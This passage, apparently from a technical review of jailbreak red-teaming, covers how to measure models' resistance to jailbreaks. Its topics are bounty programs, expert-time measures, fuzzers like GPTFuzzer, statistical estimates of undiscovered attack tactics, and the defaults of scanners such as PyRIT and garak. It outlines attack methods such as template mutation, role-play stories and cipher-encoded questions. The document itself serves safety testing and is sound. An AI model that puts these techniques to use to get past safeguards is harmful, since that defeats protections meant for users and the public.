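Anthropic has continued to pay for universal jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for one that could get past an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* raises the maximum to $35,000 for each new one, with the amount depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

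*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of the filters, uses eight questions. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as an answer from an unguarded model. Participants report how long they took to develop each jailbreak. The researchers count queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked, to exclude people who joined for other reasons.

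Template fuzzers also look for reusable attacks, but their test for success is usually easier. GPTFuzzer keeps any template that works on at least one question, while the bounty requires detailed answers to every question in the set. A fair comparison would score a fuzzer's best template by the bounty's rule.

### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found that for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same change as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The institute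 still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, says the increase was from 10 minutes to seven hours. The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of request. Davies also reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Testing only for biological misuse would therefore overestimate how well the model resists ordinary misuse, while a tester who measured only other harmful content would miss most of the progress.

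Time is a useful measure because it indicates how much effort an attack takes, which a success rate doesn't. But it depends on who the experts are, what they already know and which tools they use. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take the same team much less time to adapt to the next model. The 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general improve at that rate. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break, either. Davies reports an *R*² of 0.097 between capability and resistance, so capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

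Running a fuzzer on the same two models would help testers interpret both kinds of measurement. If the fuzzer needed 40 times as many queries on the newer model, testers might be able to use query counts as a cheaper substitute for expert time. If it needed only twice as many, or failed on both models, it would be a poor guide to the difficulty experts face.

### The cost of a finding

Li and colleagues say that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than current automated attacks. Successful human jailbreaks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, excluding time spent on failures. Against circuit breakers, people succeeded on 124 questions, in 13.9 minutes on average, and failed on 116. If each failure took one person the full half hour, the total would be about 87 hours, or 42 minutes per success. Second attempts and reviews would add to this.

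The prize money in public contests looks remarkably small when divided among the successes:

| Contest | Successes | Prize money | Prize money per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 62,000 | $171,800 | about $2.80 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 8,648 | $40,000 | about $4.60 |

These figures leave out the cost of building the scenarios and judging the attacks, and most of the labour, since many participants earned little or nothing for their time. Many successes are also variations on the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one word changed would still count.

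Human red teaming costs far more when the goal is stricter. Anthropic's February challenge paid its four winning teams an average of $13,750 each, thousands of times what the contests paid per success. The teams had to get past strong filters on a series of questions, while the contest participants needed only one bad action by an agent.

The cost of an automated search includes checking its results as well as running the queries. Suppose the museum runs a fuzzer that sends 5,000 prompts at one cent each, and the judge flags 100 answers. A tester paid $40 an hour takes three minutes to check each one, which adds $200 to the $50 spent on queries. If the real jailbreaks among them use two tactics, the museum has paid $125 per tactic. A person who spends ten hours attacking the chatbot by hand at the same rate and finds four tactics would cost $100 per tactic, so the fuzzer would be slightly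 more expensive per tactic despite being much cheaper per prompt.

The case for the fuzzer is stronger if the museum repeats the test every time it updates the chatbot. Paying a person to repeat old attacks would waste their skill, while the fuzzer can send the same prompts again for $50. If most of the answers are plain refusals, few will need checking.

### Combining people and programs

The researchers recommend combining human creativity with automated execution, although the Crucible results seem at first to count against it. Of the 347 cases that involved automation, 160 used only automated sessions and 187 also included manual ones. Users solved 76.9% of the purely automated cases and 63.1% of the mixed ones.

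Their recommendation may be right, but their figures don't support it, nor do they show that combining the methods does harm. A user whose script works at once has no need to try by hand, while one whose script fails may go back to typing. The group that used both methods would then contain more of the difficult cases, whether or not switching helps.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives better evidence for one kind of combination, in which people discover attacks and a program reuses them. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks from the challenge and ran them against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. High rates are expected on the models that people originally attacked, but the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't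 part of the challenge.

Some of these attacks were reusable templates like GPTFuzzer's seeds, and one template worked on 58% of the scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Flash. A fuzzer could use such templates as seeds, which would be newer than the 77 that Yu and colleagues collected in 2023.

Software testers have also tried involving people during a search. In their review *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, Yu and colleagues (a different group from GPTFuzzer's) found 44 works that did this. They distinguish between monitoring, in which a person watches the search to see where it is stuck, and steering, in which a person changes its course. A person who steers might prioritize some seeds, change how often the fuzzer uses each mutation, or stop it from spending time on an unproductive path.

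Both would be easy to add to a jailbreak fuzzer. After a few hundred queries, a tester could read the successful templates and notice that nearly all descend from the same story. The tester could then remove that family from the pool, add a seed with a different idea and relabel any answers the judge had misclassified. This takes only an hour or so and can prevent the fuzzer from using the rest of its budget on one trick. However, according to the review, human labour remains expensive, and methods that suit one tester or program often don't carry over to others.

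A proper test of mixed workflows would randomly assign red teamers to work by hand, supervise a fuzzer, or let one run unsupervised. Each group would have the same total budget for wages and queries, and specialists who didn't know which group had produced an attack would count the distinct tactics that worked. None of the studies described here did this.

### Attackers driven by language models

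The distinction between human and automated attacks is becoming less clear, because language models can now do more of the work that once required a person. The table shows who does what in several of the methods described so far:

| Method | Source of the ideas | Writer of the prompts | Choice of what to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's red teamers | People | People | People |
| Crucible users with scripts | Mostly people | Mostly a program | A person and a program |
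| GPTFuzzer | People, through the seeds | A language model | A fixed rule |
| Nasr and colleagues' search | A language model | A language model | A program that uses a second model's ratings |
| Mastermind | Language models, from earlier successes | A language model | A language model |

The last two methods avoid some of the limits that made GPTFuzzer look so weak compared with people. Neither depends on a pool of old templates, and Mastermind can also hold a conversation and change tactics after a refusal, as Scale AI's red teamers could and the six automated attacks couldn't. A comparison between people and single-message attacks is therefore weak evidence of how people would compare with these newer methods.

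Automated attackers are also in regular use. Dziemian and colleagues mention Shade, a Gray Swan AI system that learns to attack models and has been used in evaluations of frontier models.

It's unclear whether automated search finds new strategies. Nasr and colleagues' search tried many disguises, formats and languages without specific instructions from a person, but on a quick reading, the only strategies they noticed were already in the literature or on the internet. Results also depend on the people running the search. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work. A less experienced team with the same programs might have picked badly and reported that the defence was strong.

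Expert time and machine time overlap in a similar way. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developing such a tool takes experts time, but they can then reuse it for little more than the cost of the queries. A cost estimate therefore needs to include the experts' hours as a one-time expense, separate from the expense of each later run.

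## What a capped search can say about attacks it did not find

When a jailbreak fuzzer reaches its query limit without a success, the tester knows that those queries failed, but not whether more or different queries would have succeeded. An experiment with GPTFuzzer shows how much the result can depend on the starting templates.

### The same questions from four starting pools

Yu and colleagues used four different pools of seeds when they gave GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions that no human-written template had solved on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

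| Starting pool | Templates | Solved | Unsolved at 500 queries | Average queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The five most successful templates | 5 | 46 | 0 | 22 |
| Templates that had worked on at least one question | 30 | 45 | 1 | 106 |
| All templates | 77 | 43 | 3 | 178 |
| Templates that had worked on no question | 47 | 21 | 25 | 359 |

The model, the questions and the cap were the same every time. A tester with only the 47 unsuccessful templates would have reported that the model resisted 25 of the questions, but with the five best templates would have reported that it resisted none.

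The comparison is a little unfair to the larger pools, because Yu and colleagues could pick the five best templates only after trying all 77 on 100 questions, which took 7,700 queries. Even allowing for that, the 25 questions were safe only from short searches that began with 47 weak templates.

Before the fuzzing began, a search capped at 77 queries per question had found no successful attack for any of the 46 questions. Anyone who had stopped there would have called all 46 resistant.

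### Why the average query count misleads

When a search stops at 500 queries without success, the tester learns only that success would have taken more than 500 queries, if it ever came. Statisticians call such a result censored. A patient's survival time is censored in the same way if the patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, because the researchers know only its minimum.

Censoring makes the average of 359 queries in the last row hard to interpret. If each unsolved question counts as 500 queries, the 25 unsolved questions account for 12,500 of about 16,510 queries, and the 21 solved ones took about 191 each on average. If the average leaves out the unsolved questions, the solved ones averaged 359 each. Neither figure is the number of queries a typical question needs.

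Counting a failure as 500 queries makes the average too low. If each of the 25 unsolved questions would have taken 5,000 queries to solve, the true average would be about 2,800. If even one could never be solved from this pool, the true average would be infinite. Leaving the failures out is worse, because a fuzzer that solved one easy question and failed on the other 45 could then have the lowest average.

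The median is safer. More than half of the questions in the last row were unsolved at the cap, so the median is above 500 regardless of what would have happened with more queries. A tester can also plot the share of questions solved against the number of queries used. This curve needs no assumption about the unsolved questions, and the tester can use it to compare two fuzzers at any point up to the cap.

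Another estimate divides the total number of queries by the number of successes. If each failure counts as 500 queries, this gives about 786 queries per success for the weakest pool. This method properly accounts for the failures, but it assumes that every query has the same chance of success on every question.

### No successes in 500 tries

A run without any success still puts a limit on how often the attack works. Suppose that each query succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* queries all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

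$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 queries the limit is about 0.6%. If the true success rate were higher than that, all 500 would fail less than 5% of the time.

A rate of 0.6% is high enough to matter if an attacker can keep trying, since another 500 queries would give them a 95% chance of at least one success. Rates well below the limit matter too. At 0.1%, a tester who sends 500 queries has a 61% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who sends 5,000 has a 99% chance of at least one. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

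The calculation requires the success rate to stay the same during the test. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, distinguishes two reasons why a repeated test might give different results. One is chance, as when a chat model picks its words partly at random, which does no harm as long as the odds don't change. The other is a change in the state of the system, which invalidates the calculation. For instance, a company might update its model halfway through the test or start treating the tester's account as suspicious. Böhme recommends running every test from the same state, which for a chatbot would mean a new conversation, a fixed version of the model and an account with no history. He also points out that any such guarantee covers only failures that the checking program can recognise, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that the judge misses.

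GPTFuzzer comes closer to these conditions than one might expect when it works on a single question. It adds a new template to the pool only after a success and stops at the first success, so the pool never changes during a failed run. Without successes, the selection rule favours the templates tried least. Five hundred failed queries from the pool of 47 therefore give ten or eleven rewrites of each template, and the 0.6% limit applies to the average success rate of such rewrites.

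The 0.6% limit applies only to prompts from the search that produced it, as the results from the best pool confirm. Starting from the five best templates, the fuzzer solved all 46 questions in about 1,034 queries. Even if it had spent all of those queries on the 25 questions that the weakest pool left unsolved, its success rate on them would have been 2.4%, four times the limit. The two results are consistent because the searches sent different prompts. A human attacker would send different prompts again, so the limit can't be used to estimate how many attempts that person would need.

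### The chance of finding something new

A fuzzer often finds jailbreaks, and the tester then wants to know whether other kinds remain. Böhme studied the equivalent question for software after meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

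His answer borrows from ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rain forest never catch every species, so they estimate what they have missed from what they have caught. In Böhme's version, each test is a captured insect and each type of behaviour is a species. The discovery probability, the chance that the next test reveals a type not yet seen, is estimated with a formula known as Good-Turing:

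$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tests and $f_1$ is the number of types that turned up exactly once. If no other test in the collection has the same type as a given test, that test would have turned up a new type had it come last. This is true of exactly $f_1$ of the *n* tests, so $f_1/n$ is a reasonable guess at how often the next test will turn up a new type.

Suppose a fuzzer sends 2,000 queries to the museum's chatbot, and the tester sorts the successful jailbreaks by tactic. Five tactics appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next query reveals a new tactic is 5/2,000, or 0.25%, about one in 400. A colleague sorts the same jailbreaks more finely, separating "pretends to be a cleaner" from "pretends to be a guard" and "pretends to be the curator". Under this grouping, 20 tactics appear once, and the estimate rises to 1%. The two testers have estimated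 the chances of different events, so a discovery probability means little without the grouping used to calculate it. The grouping is best fixed before anyone looks at the results, since a tester who chooses it afterwards can pick one that raises or lowers the estimate.

A low discovery probability doesn't mean that few types are left, because there may be many rare ones. Böhme uses another estimate from ecology for the total number of types:

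$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

*S* is the number of types found so far and $f_2$ is the number found exactly twice. If the museum's tester has found 12 tactics, five of them once and two of them twice, the estimated total is 12 + 25/4, or about 18. At least six tactics are probably missing, even though the chance of finding one of them with the next query is only 0.25%. The formula tends to give a minimum, and its estimate is too low when some of the missing types are much rarer than others.

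Testers often use a cruder guide, the time since the last discovery, which can mislead. When Böhme fuzzed an image-reading program, the estimated probability of discovery fell from about 7 in a million at 12 hours to 0.8 in a million at 24 hours, because the number of routes through the code seen only once fell from 447 to 95 while the number of inputs doubled. Yet the fuzzer had found its last new route about 18 minutes before the 12-hour check and only 31 seconds before the 24-hour check, which would suggest that discovery was getting easier. A rule such as "stop after 100 queries without a new jailbreak" has the same weakness.

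If no jailbreak has succeeded and the tester counts only types of successful jailbreak, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimate, which is far too optimistic. Böhme avoids this by counting every route through the code, whether or not the program crashes. A first crash would be something new, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of seeing anything new. A jailbreak tester could likewise sort all the answers into kinds, including flat refusals, refusals in character, changes of subject and vague hints. If eight kinds of answer each appeared exactly once in 2,000 queries, the estimated chance that the next query produces a first jailbreak would be at most 0.4%. The tester would still have to decide how finely to sort the refusals.

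One prompt can also use several tactics, which complicates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the hundredth test reaches a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing formula gives a value above 10, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, and their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was one fifth of Good-Turing's.

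The same correction would suit jailbreaks, since users' jailbreaks in the WildTeaming collection combined more than six tactics on average. If one successful prompt introduces four new tactics, the tester should add only one to the count.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on* (2024) describes a program that searches for an estimator suited to a given sample. The paper reports that these estimators had substantially smaller error than Good-Turing in over 93% of runs with large enough samples. For jailbreak testing, the choice of estimator probably matters less than the grouping, which changed the museum's estimate by a factor of four.

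### When the search learns from its successes

Good-Turing assumes that the chance of finding each type stays the same throughout the test. A fuzzer that learns from its results violates this assumption by design. When GPTFuzzer works on many questions at once, it adds each successful template to the pool and uses it to generate others, so the prompts it sends late in the search differ from those it sent at the start.

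For example, suppose rewrites of the starting templates succeed once in 1,000 queries. Eventually a rewrite succeeds and joins the template pool, and rewrites of this new template succeed once in 20. If the fuzzer picks the new template half the time, the success rate jumps from 0.1% to about 2.5%. The tester could not have predicted this jump from the earlier results, because the template responsible didn't exist yet.

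Software fuzzers have the same problem, and Böhme's assessment of it has changed. In his early experiments with AFL, nobody knew the true total number of routes, so he compared earlier estimates of it with those made at 100 hours. The estimates came within 10% of the 100-hour values after 12 hours for four of six programs, and after 48 hours for the other two. Böhme took this as evidence that the estimates become reliable despite the learning. But any estimate that settles will agree with its own later value, even if both are wrong.

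His later work is more pessimistic. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) study residual risk in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, defining it as the chance that the next input reveals an error after a search has found none. They conclude that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate this risk when the fuzzer learns. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable, bringing the real risk down to that level might take a search orders of magnitude longer.

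Existing corrections are not very accurate. Lee and Böhme tested three on eight programs, with 20 day-long runs of each. One correction underestimated the discovery probability by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and about 2,600 on average. The other two, one of them their own, overestimated it by average factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimating it wastes testing time, which is much less serious than believing a system is thousands of times safer than it is. These figures come from software, and the errors for a jailbreak fuzzer could be larger or smaller.

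Learning can also lower the discovery probability for reasons unrelated to the target. If a fuzzer keeps returning to one successful family of templates, it will find the same tactic hundreds of times, and very few tactics will turn up exactly once. The estimated chance of finding a new tactic will then be low. That estimate is correct for this search, but a search that used more varied templates might still find new tactics quickly.

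A tester can avoid much of this problem by freezing the search partway through. For example, the fuzzer could learn for 1,500 queries, after which the tester fixes the template pool and the odds of selecting each template, then sends 500 more queries. If two of those 500 reveal tactics that the first 1,500 did not, the discovery probability at the moment of freezing was about 0.4%. This estimate needs no correction for learning because the fuzzer did not change during the measurement. However, the measurement uses a quarter of the query budget and describes only the frozen fuzzer. A fuzzer that kept learning might have done better.

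### Why new discoveries become expensive

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with the size of the search. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time took far more machines, because each new bug multiplied the number needed by roughly the same factor.

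The times for larger numbers of machines are estimates, not measurements. They are the recorded times divided by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. Real machines would have to spend time coordinating, so the search would take longer than estimated.

If jailbreak fuzzing followed the same pattern, and the museum's fuzzer found four tactics in its first 500 queries and one more with every doubling, the budget would grow like this:

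| Tactics found | Queries needed |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 500 |
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 32,000 |

Under this pattern, long stretches without a discovery are normal. Going from 16,000 to 20,000 queries would add only about a third of a tactic on average, so most testers would find nothing new in those 4,000 queries. They might conclude that the search had found everything, even though continuing it would turn up a tenth tactic at around 32,000 queries and an eleventh at around 64,000.

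This pattern should reassure a defender only about attackers who use the same fuzzer and similar seeds. Even with twice the budget, they will probably find little that the defender missed. In the experiment on 46 questions, changing the seeds had a larger effect than any plausible increase in the cap would have had.

### When a plateau ends

Plateaus can also end abruptly. In one of Böhme's runs, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes, and a forecast from the data up to then gave 71.7% at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had got into a large new part of the program. A typical cause of such a jump is that the fuzzer happens to produce a "magic number", a fixed value that must appear at the start of a file before the program will process the rest.

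A jailbreak search could stall and recover in a similar way. If the museum's chatbot rejects every story that doesn't mention its staff, hundreds of rewrites may fail before one happens to include a curator. Later rewrites can then build on that story.

AFL has a rule that stops a search when a full pass through its seeds finds no new route, provided it has already completed enough passes. Böhme found that this rule would have stopped the search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, at six hours, but the search found about 300 more routes by 48 hours. The same rule would have let the search of a video program continue past 48 hours, though he estimated that the search was already more than 99% complete by then.

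Other plateaus are permanent but still don't show that the target is secure. Böhme notes that all his estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can produce from its seeds and mutations. GPTFuzzer never alters the harmful question, so even if its discovery probability fell to zero, a model might still answer the first harmful question sent to it in cipher.

### Several short runs or one long one

A search can get stuck by bad luck, so it helps to restart it from the beginning. Böhme fuzzed the image-reading program ten times. In one run, the count of routes stayed at about 2,000 until around hour 65, then rose suddenly to 2,500. A tester who had only that run and stopped it after two days would have had no reason to suspect that a fifth of the routes were missing.

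If a single run has a 30% chance of finding a particular family of jailbreaks, at least one of five independent runs will find it 83% of the time. A single run five times as long may do better, because it has longer to build on its successes, or worse, because it can spend its whole budget on an early success. Nasr and colleagues found that the results of their 800-query search varied considerably between runs, which favours repeating searches of that kind over lengthening them.

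Repeated runs also give the tester something that really is independent. Suppose ten runs of 500 queries all fail. It is tempting to treat these as 5,000 independent failures and report an upper limit of 0.06% per query. But if the fuzzer learns, the queries within a run depend on each other and only the runs are independent. Ten failed runs give a 95% upper limit of

$$1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

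on the share of runs that would succeed. In other words, the results are compatible with a fuzzer that breaks the model in one run out of four. Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 failed runs, or 29,500 queries.

The runs need to differ in their starting templates. Ten runs from the 47 weak templates would vary in the order of the rewrites and the rewriting model's wording, but they would all start from the same weak pool. Using a different random selection of templates for each run would help show how much the result depends on them, and using templates collected from a different source would help more.

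### Predicting results beyond the cap

A tester who can afford only a small search might try to predict what a larger one would find. The species estimates offer one way. If *R* is the estimated number of types still missing, the formula that Böhme gives for the expected number of new types in *m* further tests comes to

$$R\left(1-\left(\frac{nR}{nR+f_1}\right)^{m}\right)$$

The museum's tester has *n* = 2,000, $f_1$ = 5 and *R* = 6.25. Another 2,000 queries should reveal about 3.4 new tactics, and the discovery probability should fall from 0.25% to about 0.11%. This example reaches the limit ecologists usually advise for such predictions, which is twice the original sample.

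On the image-reading program, Böhme used the same approach to forecast how many of the program's statements the fuzzer would reach. Eight of eleven forecasts were within one percentage point of the result. The largest errors came in the first half hour, when the fuzzer was reaching new statements fastest. This is discouraging for jailbreak fuzzing, because a 500-query search is far smaller and may never get past this early phase.

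For fuzzers that learn, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed a different method. They cut the record of a search into short stretches, during which the fuzzer changes relatively little, and shuffle the tests within each stretch so that learning no longer affects their order. They then estimate the rate of discovery in each stretch. Plotted against time with both axes on logarithmic scales, these estimates fall close to a straight line, which can be extended into the future. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

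$$U(t) = A\,t^{-b}$$

The researchers tested predictions that extended up to three times the length of the search so far. On four of five programs, the error was at most a tenth of the error from the standard ecology method.

When *b* = 1, the rate of discovery halves each time the search doubles in length, so every doubling yields the same number of discoveries. Böhme and Falk observed this pattern. If *b* is larger than 1, discoveries eventually stop, and if it is smaller, each doubling yields more than the one before. A small search gives only a rough estimate of *b*, and a small error in *b* causes a large error in predictions about much longer searches.

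Predicting how many questions a jailbreak fuzzer would solve is harder still, because different assumptions can fit the same results. The search from the 47 weak templates solved 21 of 46 questions within 500 queries, at an average of 359 queries if failures count as 500. At least three explanations match both figures to within about 4%:

| Assumption about the questions | Solved by 500 queries | Solved by 5,000 queries |
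|---|---:|---:|
| All are equally hard, with one success per 786 queries | 22 | 46 |
| Difficulty varies widely | 21 | 37 |
| 21 can be solved from these seeds and 25 never can | 21 | 21 |

For the middle row, the share of questions still unsolved after *n* queries is

$$\left(1+\frac{n}{209}\right)^{-1/2}$$

which is close to a power law once *n* is large. Each hundredfold increase in the budget then cuts the unsolved share to about a tenth. The number 209 and the exponent are choices that make the curve fit, and other pairs would fit about as well.

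The results up to 500 queries give no good reason to prefer one row over another. Yet a somewhat larger budget would succeed on every question in the first case and be wasted in the last. The individual query counts would help by showing whether successes were still arriving steadily near the cap or had become rare. But they couldn't rule out a group of questions that can be broken only after thousands of queries.

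A tester can check a prediction with a modest number of extra queries by choosing a few of the unsolved questions at random and continuing the search on those alone. Taking five of the 25 up to 5,000 queries each would require at most 22,500 more. If the first row is right, the search would almost certainly succeed on all five. If the middle row is right, it would succeed on about three, and if the last row is right, on none. Random choice matters because a tester who picked the questions that looked closest to success would make the model seem weaker than it is.

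Attacks that don't learn are the best candidates for extrapolation. Best-of-N ignores the results of earlier attempts, so its chance of success on a given question stays the same throughout the search, though the tester still has to estimate how that chance varies between questions. A forecast for a template fuzzer also has to account for the attack changing as it learns, and even an accurate forecast would apply only to that fuzzer with those seeds. A tester could not have predicted from any of the three rows that five other templates would break all 46 questions in about 1,034 queries.

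## How fuzzing is used and how its results should be reported

If a fuzzer finds no jailbreak, that is only weak evidence that the model would resist attacks the fuzzer never tried. Many uses of fuzzers don't require such evidence. Testers use them to check that an old weakness hasn't returned, compare versions of a model, collect training data and find obvious failures before manual testing starts.

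### Old weaknesses and new versions

Suppose the museum saves every prompt that has made its chatbot reveal a hiding place. After each update, a program sends the saved prompts again, and if one works, the weakness is back. Software engineers call this regression testing.

Each prompt needs several tries because chat models usually vary their answers, and a single try is more likely to miss a less reliable attack. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) recorded 312 cases in which automatic judges flagged a jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. They sent each prompt four more times, and the judges classified about 80% of the new answers as compliant too.

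If all the saved prompts fail against the new version, the developer may have trained it to refuse only those exact prompts. Mutating the prompts before sending them helps show whether the fix extends to close variants.

Saved prompts are a poor way to compare two versions of a model, because they were selected for working on the old one. If 5% of all prompts jailbreak each version, and the two sets are unrelated, only about 5% of the saved prompts will work on the new version even though it is no safer. A fresh search against each version avoids this bias, but search results vary by chance, so each version needs several runs.

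Moshood and colleagues avoided the bias differently, by mutating 97 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, a standard collection, without looking at either model's answers. Some mutations swapped in synonyms or added adjectives, and others replaced one social group with another. Both models then received the same 1,836 prompts. The judges flagged 126 of Claude's answers and 186 of GPT-5.5's, but people confirmed only 8 of those for Claude, from six original questions, and 11 for GPT-5.5, from five. These are too few confirmed cases to call either model safer.

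An update can also introduce new weaknesses. In the paper introducing garak, an open scanner for language models, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded prompts than an older GPT-3 model. The older model may have been unable to decode them. A regression test built from the older model's failures would have missed most of the new problem.

### Training on successful attacks

Goel and colleagues also used TurboFuzzLLM to produce training data. Against Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, their search found one successful prompt for each of 200 questions. They then combined the templates with 100 other questions, which gave another 971 successful prompts. They paired all 1,171 prompts with safe answers that Gemma itself had written to the same questions, trained the model on the pairs and attacked it again:

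| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| New search: questions solved, out of 200 | 100% | 26% |
| New search: queries per solved question | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| Old templates: questions solved by any template, out of 100 | 100% | 35% |
| Old templates: best single template | 75% | 16% |
| Old templates: best five together | 98% | 30% |

The test with old templates is the weaker evidence because it appears to reuse the combinations of template and question that supplied the 971 training prompts, so it largely measures whether the model learned its examples. Even so, at least one template worked on 35 of the 100 questions.

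The new search is a better test because it could develop new templates, but its 200 questions had also appeared in the training data. A larger query budget might have raised the 26%, since the search against the trained model used nearly all of its 4,000 queries, while the one against the original model succeeded on every question in fewer than 1,400. A new search could also still break the retrained model in the Rainbow Teaming experiment.

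Goel and colleagues don't report how often the trained model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 0% on every test in the table but would be useless as a museum chatbot. A fuller test would use questions that were absent from training and include harmless ones. Putting some of the harmless questions inside jailbreak templates would show whether the model has learned to refuse harmful requests or the templates themselves.

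### Screening before people test

In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, an open framework for automating red teaming for generative AI (Microsoft, 2024). A red team can run a tool like this first, fix what it finds, and save its own time for attacks the tool can't produce.

The saving is smaller if people have to check a lot of false alarms. Moshood and colleagues had three people examine each of the 312 flagged cases, and these reviewers confirmed 19, about one in 16. In 159 cases, the mutated prompt no longer had the harmful intent of the original, so answering it wasn't the failure the test was meant to find. In another 94, the harmful intent had survived or was unclear, but the model hadn't really complied.

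In a general sample of 150 mutated prompts, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the prompts flagged as successful jailbreaks. The share is lower among flagged prompts because a model readily answers a request that a mutation has made harmless, and the answer is flagged as a success. A tester who checks only a general sample of mutations will miss this problem. GPTFuzzer largely avoids it by leaving the harmful question unchanged.

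A fuzzing screen that finds no jailbreaks doesn't justify cancelling the human test, because Scale AI's human red teamers broke a defence that GPTFuzzer had completely failed to break.

### What open tools do by default

Many testers will use an existing tool with its default settings, which determine what the results can show.

PyRIT includes a version of GPTFuzzer's tree search. According to PyRIT's documentation, the search stops when it reaches its query limit or finds the number of jailbreaks the tester requested, which is one by default. The default judge is a language model that rates each answer on a scale, with a success threshold of 0.8 out of 1. A tester who supplies 100 questions and keeps these settings may therefore get a jailbreak for one question and learn nothing about the other 99.

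Azure's documentation for an older version of the fuzzer sets the default limit at ten times the number of questions multiplied by the number of templates. With 77 templates, the limit is 770 for one question and 77,000 for 100 questions, so readers can't work out the budget from a report that mentions only "default settings".

PandaGuard's source code contains another version of GPTFuzzer, set to stop after one jailbreak or 200 queries. Yu and colleagues allowed 500 queries per question.

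Garak mostly tests a model with prepared sets of prompts, called probes, and uses programs called detectors to score the answers from 0 to 1. The default configuration in garak's documentation sends each prompt five times, sets the threshold for a successful attack at 0.5 and runs only the main detector for each probe. It also sets a soft limit of 256 prompts for probes that can adjust their size, and displays a warning that the run might not be very thorough.

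The number of repetitions matters because garak marks a probe as failed if any attempt produces a bad answer. If a prompt gets a bad answer one time in ten, five attempts have a 41% chance of revealing the problem, and ten have a 65% chance. A copy of garak's introduction gives the default as ten, so two testers who both used the defaults may have run different tests. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* recommends fewer repetitions for quick development and more for statistical confidence.

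Garak can also correct its confidence intervals for detectors' mistakes if it has error measurements for the detector and at least 30 results. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the tool calculates the uncertainty in those measurements. The measurements may not hold for the model under test.

Testers can also compare a model with a reference set of other models. garak's documentation recommends recent models for this set but warns that frequent changes to it make runs hard to compare. A model's relative score can fall because the reference models improved, even if its own answers stayed the same.

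FuzzyAI, from the security company CyberArk, offers many kinds of attack besides mutation. Cankurt, in *FuzzyAI*, counts 18 techniques, including genetic algorithms and requests drawn as pictures. A tester who reports "fuzzing with FuzzyAI" should therefore name the techniques they used. By default, a language model judges whether the output is harmful, according to FuzzyAI's *Classifiers* (2024). The same page states that OpenAI's moderation service appears to be the most effective judge. That service did badly in the 2023 tests by Yu and colleagues but may have improved since.

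Tools can count partial answers differently. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* describes a judge that gives 0.3 to an answer that leaks something helpful without fully achieving the attacker's goal. With a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8, such an answer would not count as a success. If a museum's chatbot is supposed to keep an owl's location secret but tells a child that it is on the ground floor, the report would show a successful defence even though the child has learned something useful.

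Scanners usually condense these choices into a single attack success rate. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines how unstable the evaluators behind that rate can be. Giskard's *Generators*, the documentation for another scanner, describes a different limit: if a tester leaves out one of the programs that generate attacks, the report will not include the failures that program would have found.

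### How developers word their results

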